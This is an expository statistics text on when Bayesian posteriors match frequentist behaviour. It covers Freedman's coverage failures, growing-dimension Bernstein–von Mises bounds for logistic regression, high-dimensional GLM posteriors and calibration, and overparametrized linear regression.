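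Parameters that do not resemble such a draw are a more practical worry. Freedman also sketches a proof, for $\alpha=2$, that any square-summable sequence of means has another arbitrarily close to it for which the squared error shrinks only like $n^{-\rho}$, where $\rho$ can be as small as one likes. The squared error implied by the posterior is still of order $n^{-1/2}$, because the posterior's spread does not depend on the data. At these parameter values, the coverage therefore tends to zero.

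### Orthogonal distributions and a consistent estimate

Freedman's strongest result concerns the full distributions instead of the squared error. Two distributions are *orthogonal* if some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other. For every $n$ and every square-summable $\theta$, the posterior distribution of $\theta-\hat\theta$ and the sampling distribution of $\hat\theta-\theta$ are orthogonal to each other, and both are orthogonal to the sampling distribution of the MLE around the truth.

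This happens because of the coordinates far out in the sequence. If we divide each coordinate by its posterior standard deviation, all the coordinates are standard normal under the posterior. Under repeated sampling, the $i$th coordinate has variance $w_i$, which tends to zero as $i$ increases, so all but finitely many coordinates lie within 0.1 of their sampling means. Under the posterior, at most about 8% of the coordinates are that close to those means in the long run. We can therefore tell the two distributions apart with certainty by looking at enough coordinates. The last rows of the total variation table approach this limit.

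The posterior mean is still consistent. Freedman proves that $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2$ tends to zero in probability for every square-summable $\theta$, including those with very poor coverage. With $A=1$ and $\alpha=2$, the expected squared error under the prior is about 0.016 at $n=10{,}000$ and 0.0016 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. The posterior also concentrates around $\hat\theta$, so an analyst who checked only the estimate and the posterior's shrinking spread would miss the coverage failure. Rosa (2026), in *Semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems from Stein's method*, cites Freedman for this gap between concentration and coverage.

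### What can be repaired

The result depends on how fast the prior variances fall. If they fall exponentially, as $e^{-\alpha i}$, Freedman shows that the posterior and sampling distributions of the squared error merge, in probability, when $\theta$ is drawn from the prior. The number of coordinates that the data determine well then grows like $\log n$, while the band of coordinates where the prior and the data have comparable influence keeps a constant width, so the bias's share of the variance tends to zero. The full posterior and sampling distributions, however, remain orthogonal.

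Another repair is to enlarge the credible ball. Nickl (2014), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, attributes the problem to requiring coverage of exactly 95%. Multiplying the radius by a large enough constant gives sets that cover the truth with probability close to 1, at least for well-behaved parameters. In the example with $\alpha=2$, $n=10{,}000$ and $U_n=2$, increasing the radius by 10% raises the coverage from 84% to more than 99.9%. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) proves a general result about enlarged credible sets and concludes that this result "refutes Freedman's lesson".

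That seems too strong. Freedman's claim was about the posterior's own 95% credible set, and an enlarged set no longer has 95% posterior probability. Nickl adds that in applications nobody knows which constant to choose. For parameters where the error shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, no fixed constant is enough.

Changing the shape of the set works better. Freedman observed, for $\alpha=2$, that the Bayesian and frequentist distributions merge if you divide the $i$th squared error by $i^\gamma$ with $\gamma\ge1/2$, which gives less weight to the coordinates where the prior still matters. Castillo and Nickl (2012), in *Nonparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise*, develop this idea into a theorem for a wide class of priors. They replace the ball with an ellipsoid that allows larger errors in the later coordinates, and its coverage tends to exactly 95%. Their theorem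 uses a weaker notion of convergence than total variation, because the total variation version is impossible except under very specific priors. A user may not notice the change of shape, since plots of the two kinds of credible set look very similar in simulations with $n=1000$ that Nickl reproduces.

### Large finite models

In the introduction to the 1999 paper, Freedman extends the warning to models with a finite but large number of parameters, where the data "swamp the prior" only if the sample is large relative to that number. He notes that most of the difficulties already appear with the first $\sqrt n$ means in the sequence.

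The ratio of data to parameters is therefore not a sufficient guide. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, the first $\sqrt n$ means are 100 parameters, each with 10,000 measurements, which would ordinarily be plenty. But the prior standard deviation of the 100th mean is 0.01, exactly the standard error of its sample mean, so the prior and the data get equal weight in that estimate. Conversely, Bontemps's regression result gives a normal limit with only one observation per parameter, provided the prior is wide enough. In models with a quadratic log-likelihood, the relevant comparison is between the prior's width in each direction and the noise. The more parameters there are, the smaller the prior's influence in each direction must be for its combined effect to be negligible. For a fixed prior and true means of ordinary size, this comparison reduces to Freedman's rule that $n$ must be large relative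 to $d$.

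## Logistic regression: how much data each parameter needs

In a model with many Gaussian means, the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, so only the prior can make the posterior differ from the theorem's normal distribution. In most models the log-likelihood is only approximately quadratic, and the combined error of that approximation grows with the number of parameters $d$. There can therefore be too little data for the theorem to apply, even when the model is identifiable and well-specified and the prior is wide.

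Logistic regression is the standard example. It predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient develops heart disease, from $d$ measured features called *covariates*. If $X_i$ is the vector of covariates for observation $i$, the model is

$$P(Y_i=1\mid X_i)=p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-X_i^T\theta}} ,$$

where $X_i^T\theta$ is the *log-odds* of a "yes". The log-likelihood is concave, and observation $i$ contributes curvature $p_i(1-p_i)$ in the direction of $X_i$. Since $p_i$ depends on $\theta$, the curvature changes as $\theta$ moves. The third derivative, which is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)(1-2p_i)$, measures how quickly it changes. In a Gaussian linear model with known noise, the third derivative is zero.

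### The Laplace approximation

The *Laplace approximation* is a normal distribution fitted at the posterior's peak. If the posterior density is proportional to $e^{-nf(\theta)}$ and peaks at $\tilde\theta$, the approximation is $N(\tilde\theta,(nH)^{-1})$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $\tilde\theta$. An analyst can compute it from the data, whereas the variance of the normal distribution in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem depends on the unknown $\theta_0$.

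Katsevich bounds the error of this approximation. The bound measures distance by $\|u\|_H=\sqrt{u^THu}$, so that one standard deviation of the approximating normal has length $1/\sqrt n$ in every direction. A typical draw from that normal is then about $\sqrt{d/n}$ from the peak. Within a ball of radius $r\sqrt{d/n}$ around the peak, let

$$\delta_3=\sup_{\theta}\frac{\|\nabla^2f(\theta)-\nabla^2f(\tilde\theta)\|_H}{\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|_H},$$

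where the norm in the numerator is the largest change in curvature in any direction, relative to the curvature at the peak. If $f$ is convex, $r\ge6$, the ball lies inside the parameter space and $r\delta_3\sqrt{d/n}\le\tfrac12$, then the total variation distance between the posterior and its Laplace approximation is at most

$$\frac{\delta_3\,d}{\sqrt{2n}}+3e^{-dr^2/9}.$$

With $r=6$ the second term is $3e^{-4d}$, which is negligible unless $d$ is very small.

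Consider a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If the parameter is the log-odds of heads and the prior is flat, $\delta_3$ is close to $|1-2p|/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ at large $n$, which is the absolute skewness of a single toss. It is near 0 for a fair coin, about 0.41 for $p=0.6$ and about 2.7 for $p=0.9$. Making the first term equally small therefore takes about 43 times as many tosses for $p=0.9$ as for $p=0.6$.

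The size of $\delta_3$ can grow with $d$. Katsevich gives the example of the function $\frac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\frac{1}{6}\left|\sum_i\theta_i\right|^3$, for which $\delta_3=d^{3/2}$ and the bound is small only if $n$ is much larger than $d^5$. Whether the bound is small therefore depends on the model's $\delta_3$ as well as on $n$ and $d$.

Two more steps lead from the Laplace approximation to the theorem. The first removes the prior, which has little effect if the log-prior changes negligibly over one posterior standard deviation in any direction and the prior's maximum density is larger than its density at $\theta_0$ by at most a factor exponential in $d$. The second replaces the curvature at the MLE with the curvature at $\theta_0$. The MLE is typically about $\sqrt{d/n}$ from $\theta_0$, so the curvature differs by up to about $\delta_3\sqrt{d/n}$ in each direction. Over $d$ directions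 this adds up to a total variation error of order $\sqrt d\cdot\delta_3\sqrt{d/n}=\delta_3d/\sqrt n$, the same order as the error of the Laplace approximation.

### From d³ to d²

Around 1999, Subhashis Ghosal proved the first versions of the theorem that let the number of parameters grow. They covered linear regression and exponential families, a class that includes the normal, Poisson and multinomial distributions. Vladimir Spokoiny, partly with Maxim Panov, later extended them to general smooth models. All of these results require $n$ to be much larger than $d^3$. On the frequentist side, Stephen Portnoy had shown in 1988 that the MLE in exponential families is approximately normal when $n$ is much larger than $d^2$. For two decades it was unclear whether Bayesian inference really needed more data or whether a better proof would require less.

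The cubic condition comes from the Taylor expansion of the log-posterior. After the quadratic term, the remainder can be as large as $n\,\delta_3\|\theta-\tilde\theta\|_H^3/6$. At a distance of $\sqrt{d/n}$ this bound is $\delta_3d^{3/2}/(6\sqrt n)$, so it is small throughout the relevant region only if $n$ is much larger than $d^3$. Spokoiny (2013), in *Bernstein – von Mises Theorem for growing parameter dimension*, uses this kind of bound and stresses that the normal approximation follows entirely from the smoothness of the likelihood, without the central limit theorem.

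Katsevich bounds the gradient of the remainder instead of the remainder itself. Near the peak the posterior is strongly log-concave, so a *log-Sobolev inequality* applies, which bounds the distance between two distributions by the average squared difference between the gradients of their log-densities. The gradient of a cubic remainder is quadratic, so it has one fewer factor of the distance from the peak, $\sqrt{d/n}$. In units of posterior standard deviations, the gradients differ by about $\sqrt n\cdot\delta_3\cdot d/n=\delta_3d/\sqrt n$. Farther from the peak, convexity makes $f$ grow at least linearly, so the tails contribute little.

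For logistic regression, Katsevich assumes independent standard normal covariates and a coefficient vector $\theta_0$ of bounded length, so the log-odds do not become extreme as $d$ grows. With high probability over the covariates, $\delta_3$ stays below a constant. If the prior meets the conditions above and $d^2/n\to0$, the posterior approaches the theorem's normal distribution in total variation. The prior's influence therefore vanishes, and credible sets of regular form have the right coverage whenever the MLE has its usual normal distribution. Requiring $n$ to grow faster than $d^2$, rather than $d^3$, also removes the apparent gap between Bayesian and frequentist inference in this model.

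### What the conditions mean for a thousand parameters

The table compares sufficient conditions for four models. They leave out constants, so the last column gives orders of magnitude.

| Model | Sufficient condition | Observations for $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, known noise variance, wide enough prior | $d\le n$ | at least $10^3$ |
| Logistic regression, normal covariates | $d^2\ll n$ | well above $10^6$ |
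| Probabilities of $d+1$ equally likely categories | $d^3\ll n$ | well above $10^9$ |
| Linear regression, unknown noise variance | $d^2(\log n)^3\ll n$ | well above $10^{10}$ |

The first row is Bontemps's result. It is consistent with Katsevich's analysis, since a quadratic log-likelihood has $\delta_3=0$, which leaves the prior as the only source of error.

The categories need more data than logistic regression because $\delta_3$ depends on the rarest category. If that category has probability $\theta_{\min}$, then $\delta_3$ is of order $1/\sqrt{\theta_{\min}}$, and Katsevich's condition is $d^2/(n\theta_{\min})\to0$. With 1,001 equally likely categories, $\theta_{\min}=1/1001$, so $\delta_3$ is of order $\sqrt d$ and the condition requires $n$ well above $10^9$. The condition is stricter when the probabilities are unequal. If the rarest of the 1,001 categories has probability one in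 a million, the threshold rises to $10^{12}$.

These conditions are sufficient, but a rough calculation indicates that the one for equal categories is stricter than necessary. The coefficient $\delta_3$ describes the worst direction, in which one category's probability changes and the others adjust slightly. A typical posterior draw changes all the probabilities at once. Each category then contributes a cubic error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. Because these errors have mixed signs, their sum is of order $\sqrt d\cdot\sqrt{d/n}=d/\sqrt n$, without the extra factor of $\sqrt d$. For a flat prior and $n=10^8$, adding up the leading terms gives a total variation distance below 0.1, even though $d^2/(n\theta_{\min})$ is about 10 and Katsevich's bound is uninformative.

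The last row of the table comes from *On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions* (Yano and Kato, 2018), which bounds the difference between coverage and posterior probability for boxes that limit every coefficient at once. Its condition for the theorem improves on an earlier one, $d^3\ll n$, only when $d$ reaches the tens of thousands. At $d=1{,}000$ the factor $(\log n)^3$ is about 12,500, which makes it numerically stricter than the old one. The new condition is also far from necessary in simple cases. With a flat prior on the coefficients, $d\ll n$ is enough, because the data determine the noise variance to within a relative error of about $1/\sqrt n$, and across $d$ coefficients this error changes the posterior by about $\sqrt{d/n}$ in total variation.

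The best possible general rate for the Laplace approximation is $d/\sqrt n$, because earlier work by Katsevich proved matching lower bounds. According to Katsevich, it is still an open question whether the Bernstein–von Mises theorem itself needs $n\gg d^2$. The Laplace error and the error from moving the curvature to $\theta_0$ have the same order, so a lower bound on the Laplace error does not imply a lower bound on the two errors combined.

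### Variational and sequential approximations

Exact posteriors take a lot of computation when $d$ is large, so many analysts use *variational* methods, which search a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. Yan, Xu and Wang (2025), in *Variational Bernstein-von Mises theorem with increasing parameter dimension*, study models with unobserved variables, such as mixtures, and a family in which all parameters are independent. Their quadratic expansion has an error of order $\sqrt{d^3/n}$, so $n$ must again be much larger than $d^3$ for the error to be small.

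Even with enough data, the limit in Yan and colleagues' theorem is the normal distribution with independent coordinates that is closest to the usual limit. It is too narrow when the parameters are correlated. For example, if the exact posterior of two parameters is normal with correlation 0.9, the variational standard deviations are 44% of the exact ones, and a nominal 95% interval has about 61% coverage. Coverage is wrong at any sample size, even when the prior no longer has any influence and the approximation is exactly normal.

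Lee, Choi and Chae (2025), in *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem*, analyse a procedure for data that arrive in batches. It updates the posterior with each batch, replaces the result with the closest normal distribution and uses that as the prior for the next batch. They prove that the final distribution is close to the posterior from all the data if each batch is much larger than $d^3$, when $d$ grows as a power of the total sample size. With a thousand parameters, this condition requires well over a billion observations per batch, however many batches there are. They conjecture that updating after every observation fails, and in their simulations it produces estimates with clearly larger errors than an analysis of the full data.

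### A fixed ratio of parameters to observations

None of these results covers logistic regression with 4,000 observations and 800 covariates, because $d^2$ is then 160 times as large as $n$. Statisticians study the posterior in such cases by letting $n$ and $d$ grow together with the ratio $\kappa=d/n$ fixed, so that the total amount of data grows without limit but the amount per parameter stays constant.

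If the covariates have variance 1 and every coefficient keeps a fixed size, the standard deviation of the log-odds grows like $\sqrt d$, and nearly every outcome becomes certain as $d$ grows. To keep the outcomes uncertain, a typical coefficient must shrink like $1/\sqrt d$. Its standard error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. When $d/n$ is fixed, these two rates are the same, so a typical coefficient stays the same number of standard errors from zero as the data set grows.

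It is convenient to multiply the coefficients by $\sqrt n$ and divide the covariates by $\sqrt n$, which leaves the log-odds unchanged. The covariates then have variance $1/n$, and the Fisher information about one coefficient from the whole data set is about

$$\sum_{i=1}^n X_{ij}^2\,p_i(1-p_i)\;\le\;\frac14\sum_{i=1}^nX_{ij}^2\;\approx\;\frac14 .$$

The data provide a bounded amount of information about each coefficient, as they would about a single Gaussian mean if $\sigma$ stayed fixed. If the log-odds have variance 5 and $\kappa=0.2$, the root-mean-square coefficient is 5 in these units, and the classical standard error is 2.66.

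### The prior survives in the limit

Sáenz and Sur (2026), in *Characterizing Finite-Dimensional Posterior Marginals in High-Dimensional GLMs via Leave-One-Out*, derive the limiting posterior of a single coefficient in this regime. Their result covers *generalized linear models*, a class that includes linear and logistic regression. The covariates are independent $N(0,1/n)$ variables, and the analyst gives each coefficient the same smooth, strongly log-concave prior density $\mu$, which need not match the distribution of the true coefficients. The posterior density of coefficient $j$ then approaches

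$$\text{constant}\times\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(b-m_j)^2}{2v}\Big)\,\mu(b),\qquad m_j=\alpha\,\theta_{0j}+sZ_j ,$$

where $Z_j$ is a standard normal variable that depends on the data. The constants $\alpha$, $s$ and $v$ solve a system of equations involving the model, the prior, the ratio $\kappa$ and the distribution of the true coefficients. Sáenz and Sur assume that this system has a unique solution.

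The Gaussian factor acts as the likelihood, and its variance $v$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. The prior therefore still affects the limiting posterior, and a coefficient's limiting posterior is normal only if its prior is. The full posterior does not concentrate on the true values either. The average squared difference per coefficient between a posterior draw and the true values tends to a constant, which is typically positive. In a logistic example solved numerically, this constant increases with $\kappa$.

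In their proof, Sáenz and Sur compare the full posterior with the posterior from a model that leaves out one covariate. Adding the covariate back changes the log-likelihood by a term linear in its coefficient, a quadratic term and a remainder of order $1/\sqrt n$. Completing the square gives a Gaussian factor, as in the classical proof. But the width of that factor stays fixed as $n$ grows, so the prior density is no longer nearly constant across it.

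Linear regression with noise variance 1 and standard normal priors has an explicit solution, and it allows a calculation of coverage. In this case $\alpha=1$ and

$$\frac1v=\sqrt{1+\frac{\kappa^2}{4}}-\frac\kappa2,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+v}.$$

If the true coefficients have mean zero and mean square 1, as the prior implies, then $s^2=v$, and the coverage formula for a single Gaussian mean applies with $\sigma^2=v$ and $\tau=1$.

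| Ratio $\kappa=d/n$ | $v$ | $w$ | Coverage at $\theta_{0j}=0$ | Coverage at $\theta_{0j}=2$ | Coverage at $\theta_{0j}=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 99% | 78% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 99.6% | 77% | 38% |
| 1 | 1.62 | 0.38 | 99.8% | 73% | 26% |

Adding observations at the same $\kappa$ leaves every entry in the table unchanged, unlike the case of one Gaussian mean with a fixed prior, where more measurements eventually correct the coverage.

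In the first row, the prior gets half the weight even though $\kappa$ is near zero, because its standard deviation in the original units is $1/\sqrt n$ and it narrows as fast as the likelihood. A high ratio of parameters to observations is therefore not the only reason the prior persists. Such a prior would also persist in a model with one parameter, but nobody would have a reason to choose it there. When $d/n$ is fixed, a prior that allows for moderate probabilities must have a standard deviation of order $1/\sqrt d$, which is also of order $1/\sqrt n$. For example, a prior standard deviation of 1 on each of 1,000 coefficients, with covariates of variance 1, implies log-odds with a standard deviation of about 32, and so probabilities near 0 or 1 for almost every observation.

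A poor prior does more damage here than in the Gaussian means model because errors in estimating one coefficient affect the estimates of the others. In the linear example, $s^2=1+\kappa\times\text{(mean squared error of the posterior means)}$, so errors in estimating the other coefficients act as extra noise. If the true coefficients are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, twice the prior's, the average coverage of the 95% intervals is about 78% when $\kappa$ is near zero and about 73% when $\kappa=1$.

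Sáenz and Sur check their limit by simulation in a logistic model with $n=1000$ and $\kappa=1$. They use a Beta(2,2) prior and true coefficients that follow a Beta(2,5) distribution. They sample the posterior of one coefficient with four Markov chains of 1,000 draws each. The histogram of draws closely follows the predicted density, and the quantiles match well. The agreement supports the formula for the posterior's shape at a realistic sample size, but the simulation does not measure coverage over repeated data sets.

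They regard the prior's lasting influence as a possible advantage, since a well-chosen prior can keep improving estimates however large the data set becomes. In a logistic model with true coefficients of $+1$ and $-1$ and a standard normal prior, the posterior mean has a much smaller mean squared error than the MLE at every ratio they plot. The prior is deliberately wrong, because its density is highest at zero and none of the coefficients are there. The prior therefore doesn't have to be right to improve accuracy, but correct coverage is a stricter requirement.

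### The maximum likelihood estimate fails too

With $d/n$ fixed, the MLE is no longer the right centre for the theorem's normal distribution, and the Fisher information no longer gives the right variance. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulate the case described above with $n=4000$, $d=800$ and log-odds of variance 5. This gives five observations per coefficient, which many analysts would consider acceptable.

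On average, the MLE inflates the coefficients by a factor of 1.499, so a true coefficient of 10 is estimated as about 15. The estimates also vary more than classical theory predicts. For a coefficient that is truly zero, their standard deviation is about 4.75 instead of 2.66. The theorem's normal distribution would give an interval of $\pm1.96\times2.66$ around the MLE, which covers a true zero only about 73% of the time. For a true coefficient of 5, the bias reduces coverage to about 66%.

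Standard significance tests have the same problem. When Sur and Candès apply the likelihood-ratio test to a coefficient that is truly zero, the p-value is below 5% in 10.8% of data sets and below 0.01% in 0.136% of them. The second rate is almost 14 times the nominal rate, so testing thousands of covariates with a strict threshold would produce many false discoveries.

Sur and Candès predict these errors from three equations that depend only on $\kappa$ and the variance of the log-odds. At $\kappa=0.1$ the slope falls to 1.168, and it approaches 1 as $\kappa$ goes to zero. When $\kappa=0.1$ and $n=8000$, their corrected distribution gives p-values below 5% in 5.01% of simulations. The predictions also remain accurate when the covariates are simulated genetic variants with values 0, 1 and 2 instead of normal variables.

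At higher ratios the MLE may not exist. If some hyperplane separates the "yes" observations from the "no" observations, the likelihood keeps rising as the coefficients go to infinity. When the outcomes are independent of the covariates, such a hyperplane exists with probability tending to 1 if $\kappa>1/2$, and a stronger relationship lowers this threshold. The posterior under a flat prior then has infinite total mass, because the likelihood does not decay in the separating direction, so an analyst needs a proper prior.

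A better centre than the MLE might restore the theorem, but Sáenz and Sur leave open which frequentist estimator that would be. They compare the MLE and the posterior mean after dividing each by its own multiplicative bias. The corrected posterior mean is still more accurate than the corrected MLE, but less accurate than the uncorrected posterior mean, because removing the bias increases the variance.

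### Calibration of predicted probabilities

Many users of logistic regression care more about the predicted probabilities than about the coefficients. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the new cases it gives a 75% probability, about 75% are positive. Calibration averages over new cases, whereas coverage averages over repeated data sets with the parameter held fixed.

*Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) compares two classifiers with $n/d$ fixed. One is ordinary logistic regression, which predicts from a single estimated coefficient vector. The other averages predictions over the exact posterior, using the true prior for the coefficients and the true noise level. The data come from a probit model, in which the probability of a positive outcome follows the normal distribution function instead of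 the logistic curve.

Clarté and colleagues prove that the Bayesian classifier is calibrated at every probability level and every ratio $n/d$. This requires neither a normal posterior nor prior washout. Like the closely related identity for coverage averaged over the prior, the result assumes that the prior describes the true coefficients. The classifier's probabilities can still be wrong for individual cases. With few observations per parameter, it gives most cases a probability near 50%, while the true probabilities may be much closer to 0 or 1.

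Logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident. With ten observations per parameter and moderate noise, it misclassifies 17.4% of new cases, compared with 17.3% for the Bayesian classifier and 14.8% for a classifier that knows the true coefficients. The first two error rates are almost the same, but only the Bayesian classifier's probabilities are reliable. In a noisier example, the data become separable below about 2.4 observations per parameter. The estimated coefficients then diverge, and cases with a predicted probability of 75% are positive only about half the time.

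More data per parameter reduces the overconfidence but does not eliminate it here. In the noisier example, the calibration error at a predicted probability of 75% levels off at about 0.1 percentage points, because the logistic curve does not exactly match the probit model. Yu Bai, Song Mei and Caiming Xiong found in 2021 that the error goes to zero in proportion to $d/n$ when the data follow a logistic model.

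Most practitioners add a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, which amounts to using a normal prior and reporting only the posterior's peak. Clarté and colleagues show that a weak penalty leaves the classifier overconfident and a strong one makes it underconfident. Choosing the penalty to minimise the logistic loss on held-out data usually gives better calibration than choosing it to minimise the number of classification errors, with almost the same accuracy. With the better-calibrated penalty, however, the Bayesian probabilities vary more among cases with the same predicted probability, so the prediction for any one case can be less reliable even though the average is closer to correct.

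## Linear regression and wide networks with more parameters than observations

In the examples with a fixed ratio $d/n$, the data carried some information about every coefficient. Once $d$ exceeds $n$, some combinations of coefficients have no effect on any fitted value, and for those combinations the posterior equals the prior. Linear regression shows this exactly. The model is

$$y=X\theta+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2I_n),\qquad \theta\sim N(0,\tau^2I_d),$$

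where row $i$ of the $n\times d$ matrix $X$ holds the inputs for observation $i$. As with the Gaussian means, the posterior is exactly normal for every $n$ and $d$, so any failure must come from the prior. In this section, an *overparametrized* model is one with more parameters than observations.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose there are two coefficients and both inputs always have the same value $x_i$, as when a data set records one length in two columns. Then $y_i=x_i(\theta_1+\theta_2)+\varepsilon_i$, and the likelihood depends only on the sum of the coefficients, as in the earlier example with $\alpha+\beta$. Under the prior, the sum and the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$ are independent, each with variance $2\tau^2$. The posterior variance of the sum is

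$$\Big(\frac{1}{2\tau^2}+\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{-1},$$

which goes to zero as data accumulate. The difference keeps its prior distribution, $N(0,2\tau^2)$, for every $n$. The table shows posterior standard deviations when $\tau=\sigma=1$ and every $x_i$ is $1$ or $-1$.

| Observations | Sum | Difference | $\theta_1$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 0.72 |
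| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The uncertainty about $\theta_1$ falls at first, because the sum carries information about it, and then stops falling. If the true sum is 2, the 95% interval for $\theta_1$ settles at $1\pm1.39$. This interval contains the true $\theta_1$ if the coefficients are 1.5 and 0.5, but not if they are 3 and $-1$. No amount of data can distinguish the two cases, since both give the same distribution of $y$.

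### The posterior in each direction

With many coefficients, the eigenvectors of $X^TX$ play the part of the sum and the difference. Let $v_1,\dots,v_d$ be perpendicular eigenvectors of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j\ge0$, and let $\beta_j=v_j^T\theta$ be the component of $\theta$ in direction $j$. A rotation leaves the prior unchanged, so the $\beta_j$ are independent $N(0,\tau^2)$ variables. The squared error separates in the same way:

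$$\|y-X\theta\|^2=\text{constant}+\sum_{\lambda_j>0}\lambda_j(\beta_j-z_j)^2,\qquad z_j=\frac{v_j^TX^Ty}{\lambda_j}.$$

Each direction with $\lambda_j>0$ is therefore a Gaussian mean that the data measure with noise variance $\sigma^2/\lambda_j$. The earlier formula for one mean gives the posterior

$$\beta_j\mid y\;\sim\;N\big(w_jz_j,\;(1-w_j)\tau^2\big),\qquad w_j=\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

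If $\lambda_j=0$, then $Xv_j=0$, so moving $\theta$ along $v_j$ changes no fitted value. In this case $w_j=0$, and the posterior of $\beta_j$ is the same as its prior, $N(0,\tau^2)$.

A matrix with $n$ rows has at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues. With $n=1{,}000$ and $d=10{,}000$, the posterior is therefore identical to the prior in at least 9,000 directions. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, prove that the variance is unchanged in $d-n$ directions and extend the result to generalized linear models, including logistic regression.

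For the original coefficients, the posterior variance averages at least $0.9\tau^2$, so a typical interval is at most about 5% narrower than before the data arrived. The theorem's normal distribution does not exist here, because the Fisher information has no inverse and infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data equally well.

### Intervals in unseen directions

In an unseen direction, one with $\lambda_j=0$, the 95% credible interval is $\pm1.96\tau$. The inputs affect it only by determining the direction, and it does not depend on $y$. If we hold the inputs fixed and redraw the noise, the interval stays the same, so its coverage is 100% if the true component lies within $1.96\tau$ of zero and 0% otherwise.

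This coverage still averages 95% over the prior. But if the true components have standard deviation $2\tau$, only about 67% of the unseen intervals contain the true value. A credible ball for all 9,000 unseen components is even more sensitive to a wrong prior variance, as it was for the Gaussian means. If their true mean square is 5% above $\tau^2$, the 95% ball never contains the true components.

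A single original coefficient depends on both learned and unseen directions, so the coverage of its interval can lie between 0% and 100% when the inputs are redrawn too. For example, with 1,000 observations of 10,000 independent standard normal inputs, very little noise, and other coefficients with mean square $\tau^2$, a 95% interval covers a coefficient of size $2\tau$ about 58% of the time and one of size $3\tau$ less than 1% of the time.

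A wider prior restored the theorem in Bontemps's regression result, where $d$ was at most $n$, but it cannot do so when $d > n$. As $\tau$ grows, $w_j$ approaches 1 in the learned directions and the prior's influence there vanishes, but the intervals in the unseen directions grow without limit and reach 100% coverage only by including every value.

### The effective number of parameters

Since $w_j$ is the share of the estimate that comes from the data, the sum of these shares counts how many parameters the data have determined:

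$$\gamma=\sum_{j=1}^d w_j=\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

In *Bayesian interpolation* (1992), MacKay calls $\gamma$ the "number of good parameter measurements" and credits the approach to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. A well-measured direction adds nearly 1 to $\gamma$ and a direction the data don't measure adds 0, so $\gamma$ cannot exceed $n$. It is usually not a whole number, because the data only partly determine many directions.

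The effective number also links uncertainty about parameters to uncertainty about predictions. The data reduce the total variance of the coefficients from $d\tau^2$ to $(d-\gamma)\tau^2$. The posterior variance of the fitted value $x_i^T\theta$, averaged over the training inputs, is $\sigma^2\gamma/n$. A model's coefficients can therefore have a large total variance while its fitted values have a small variance.

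MacKay also uses $\gamma$ to choose the prior variance. The most probable $\tau^2$ is the squared length of the posterior mean divided by $\gamma$, as if the analyst were estimating the variance from a sample of $\gamma$ coefficients. This can correct a badly chosen $\tau$, but only the learned directions contribute to the estimate. Using it for the unseen directions assumes that the coefficients there are equally large, which the data cannot test.

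### Why predictions can still be good

A prediction at a new input $x$ needs only the combination $x^T\theta$. Its posterior variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(x^T\theta\mid y)=\tau^2\sum_{j=1}^d(1-w_j)(v_j^Tx)^2 .$$

An unseen direction adds nothing to this sum if the new input $x$ has no component along it, so the sum depends on how much of $x$ lies in directions that the training inputs covered.

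Two data sets show how large the difference can be. Both have $n=1{,}000$, $d=10{,}000$, inputs of variance 1, noise variance 1 and prior variance $\tau^2=1/10{,}000$, which gives $x^T\theta$ a prior variance of 1. In one data set the inputs are independent. In the other they are all linear functions of the same 50 underlying quantities, which contribute equally.

| | Independent inputs | Inputs with 50 underlying quantities |
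|---|---|---|
| Directions that keep the prior | 9,000 | 9,950 |
| Effective number of parameters | about 490 | about 48 |
| Posterior variance of a new prediction | about 0.95 | about 0.05 |

The second data set has more unseen directions and a lower effective number of parameters, yet its predictions are far more certain. All its new inputs lie in the 50 learned directions, so the problem is effectively a regression with 50 parameters and 1,000 observations. The 95% interval for $x^T\theta$ has about 96% coverage where the true value is zero and 93% where it is two prior standard deviations from zero. With independent inputs, about 90% of the squared length of a new input lies in unseen directions, so the data can improve the prediction only a little.

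Real inputs usually fall between these extremes: they have a few directions of large variance and many of small variance. *Bayesian Analysis for Over-parameterized Linear Model via Effective Spectra* (Wakayama and Imaizumi, 2023) studies regression with such inputs without assuming that most coefficients are near zero. The method uses half the data to estimate the leading directions of the inputs, restricts the prior to those directions, and computes the likelihood from the other half. Wakayama and Imaizumi prove that the posterior concentrates in prediction error even when $d$ is much larger than $n$. The rate depends on the tail of the input variances instead of on $d$, and the variance outside the leading directions limits how fast the error can shrink.

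For a fixed noise variance, they also prove that the posterior approaches a truncated normal distribution in total variation. This resembles the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, but it holds because the prior sets the components outside the chosen directions to zero. The posterior therefore has no uncertainty about those components, and a true coefficient vector with a large component there would lie outside every credible set. Predictions can still be good in that case, provided new inputs hardly vary in the corresponding directions.

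Their work builds on *benign overfitting*, in which a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still predicts well. The frequentist estimator in that literature is the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly, which is also the limit of the posterior mean as $\tau$ grows. The point predictions can therefore converge to useful values while the credible intervals for directions absent from the data widen without limit.

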